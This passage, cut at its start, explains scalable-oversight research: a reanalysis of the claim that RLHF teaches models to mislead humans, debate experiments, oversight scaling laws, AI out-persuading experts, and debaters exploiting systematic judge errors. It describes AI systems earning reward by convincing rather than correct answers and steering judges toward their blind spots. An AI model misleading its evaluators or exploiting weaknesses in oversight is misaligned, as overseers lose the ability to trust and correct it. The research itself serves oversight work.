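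However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found problems in the training setup that gave the model little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The code also cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

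Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used the general reward model, but with a newer language model, and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. They found that the programming setup had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain the other two models or repeat the human evaluation.

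The original experiment is therefore good evidence that people can be misled in the same way, but poor evidence of how often normal training produces this result. The model mostly earned reward by being right when it could.

### Debate in practice

Early experiments on debate were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about passages that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one, while AI judges did so 76% and 48% of the time. The judges could see which of the debaters' quotations from the passage were genuine, so they did not have to rely on persuasion alone.

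Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). On every kind of task, debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for a randomly assigned answer. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, but on other tasks the results of this comparison were mixed.

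Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed earlier work that had supported simple oversight methods. They concluded that the methods had probably looked effective partly because the human evaluators knew things the models did not. This knowledge gap shrinks as models improve. The simple methods they tested themselves gave no overall advantage. People who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong, so giving evaluators more time and information may not remove a shared bias.

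*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates how the success rate of oversight changes with the gap in ability between overseer and opponent. It fits curves to the results of four games between AI overseers and AI opponents, with ability measured on the Elo scale used in chess. When the opponent is about 400 points stronger, a gap at which the stronger player in chess would be expected to score about 91%, the estimated success rate of oversight is 52% in debate and between 9% and 14% in the other three games. These estimates don't show whether different overseers would fail on the same cases.

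People may also be at a growing disadvantage when an AI system tries to persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters and other experts, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

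The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, since coached experts matched an AI system that had to write at human speed and length. A debate could impose similar limits and would also give each AI system an opponent of similar ability. The experiments measured persuasion rather than whether people reached the truth, so they do not show that the wrong side would win such a debate. But they show that a judge's resistance to persuasion is a weak safeguard when only one side has a capable AI system.

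### Small questions, chosen by the debaters

Supporters of debate reply that the judge decides only a small final question, such as whether one receipt is allowable, and that people who would misjudge a long report could still answer it correctly. UK AISI describes the aim of scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably.

Even rare human errors can matter in debate, because the debaters choose the question. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguishes the questions people normally face from those that trained debaters bring to them. If people are wrong about 1% of normal questions and every debate ends in that 1%, their error rate in debates is 100%. Bowkis and colleagues raise the related problem that existing methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence, so ten arguments with the same hidden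 flaw could look like ten independent reasons.

Irving suggests a protocol that tolerates some systematic error. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may overrule the judge on any set of questions that makes up at most a share ε of an agreed distribution. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins only when her argument would survive errors on any such set. Bob can't write out his decision for every possible question, so a frozen copy of him decides when to overrule the judge. The protocol checks on randomly drawn questions that the copy doesn't do so too often.

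The researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no known right answer. He also pointed out that the questions relevant to a single dispute may be a tiny share of all questions. For example, if ε is 1%, Bob could reject everything the judge says about one software library, because far fewer than 1% of questions concern it, and Alice could then lose even when she is right.

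Irving replied that larger teams with more time can sometimes provide more accurate answers, which gives some evidence about ε. Developers could also raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. He acknowledged that this isn't ideal, since it sets ε by what the system can tolerate rather than by how often people are wrong.

AISI's list of open questions includes how to design a version of prover-estimator debate in which the estimator can block questions that exploit systematic human bias. In the existing version, an estimator that correctly predicts a biased answer is not penalized, so the debate can end in that answer.

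### An experiment to separate the two accounts

Researchers could test whether debates lead judges to make the same mistakes by using problems with known answers, such as disputes about small programs that a computer can check completely. They would collect 500 yes-or-no questions from the ends of debates between untrained debaters and another 500 after training the debaters to win. Eleven judges who took no part in the training would answer each question independently.

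Suppose individual judges are wrong 30% of the time on the 500 questions from trained debaters. If their mistakes are independent and all questions are equally hard, the majority should be wrong on about 39 questions. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority should be wrong on 150.

Training might also make the questions harder. Judges who could not tell which answer was right would choose correctly about half the time, so their votes would split roughly evenly. Questions on which most judges confidently choose the same wrong answer would be evidence of a shared bias, especially if they became more common with further training. Researchers would need to put the questions with the most lopsided wrong votes to larger panels, because a few such votes will occur by chance among 500 questions.

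*Can we trust the judge?*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests analysing judges with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well judges distinguish right answers from wrong ones and how readily they approve answers in general. If training only makes judges readier to approve, developers can compensate by requiring stronger evidence. But if training makes right and wrong answers look the same to every judge, a stricter threshold or a larger panel won't help, and the judges will need a different way to check answers.
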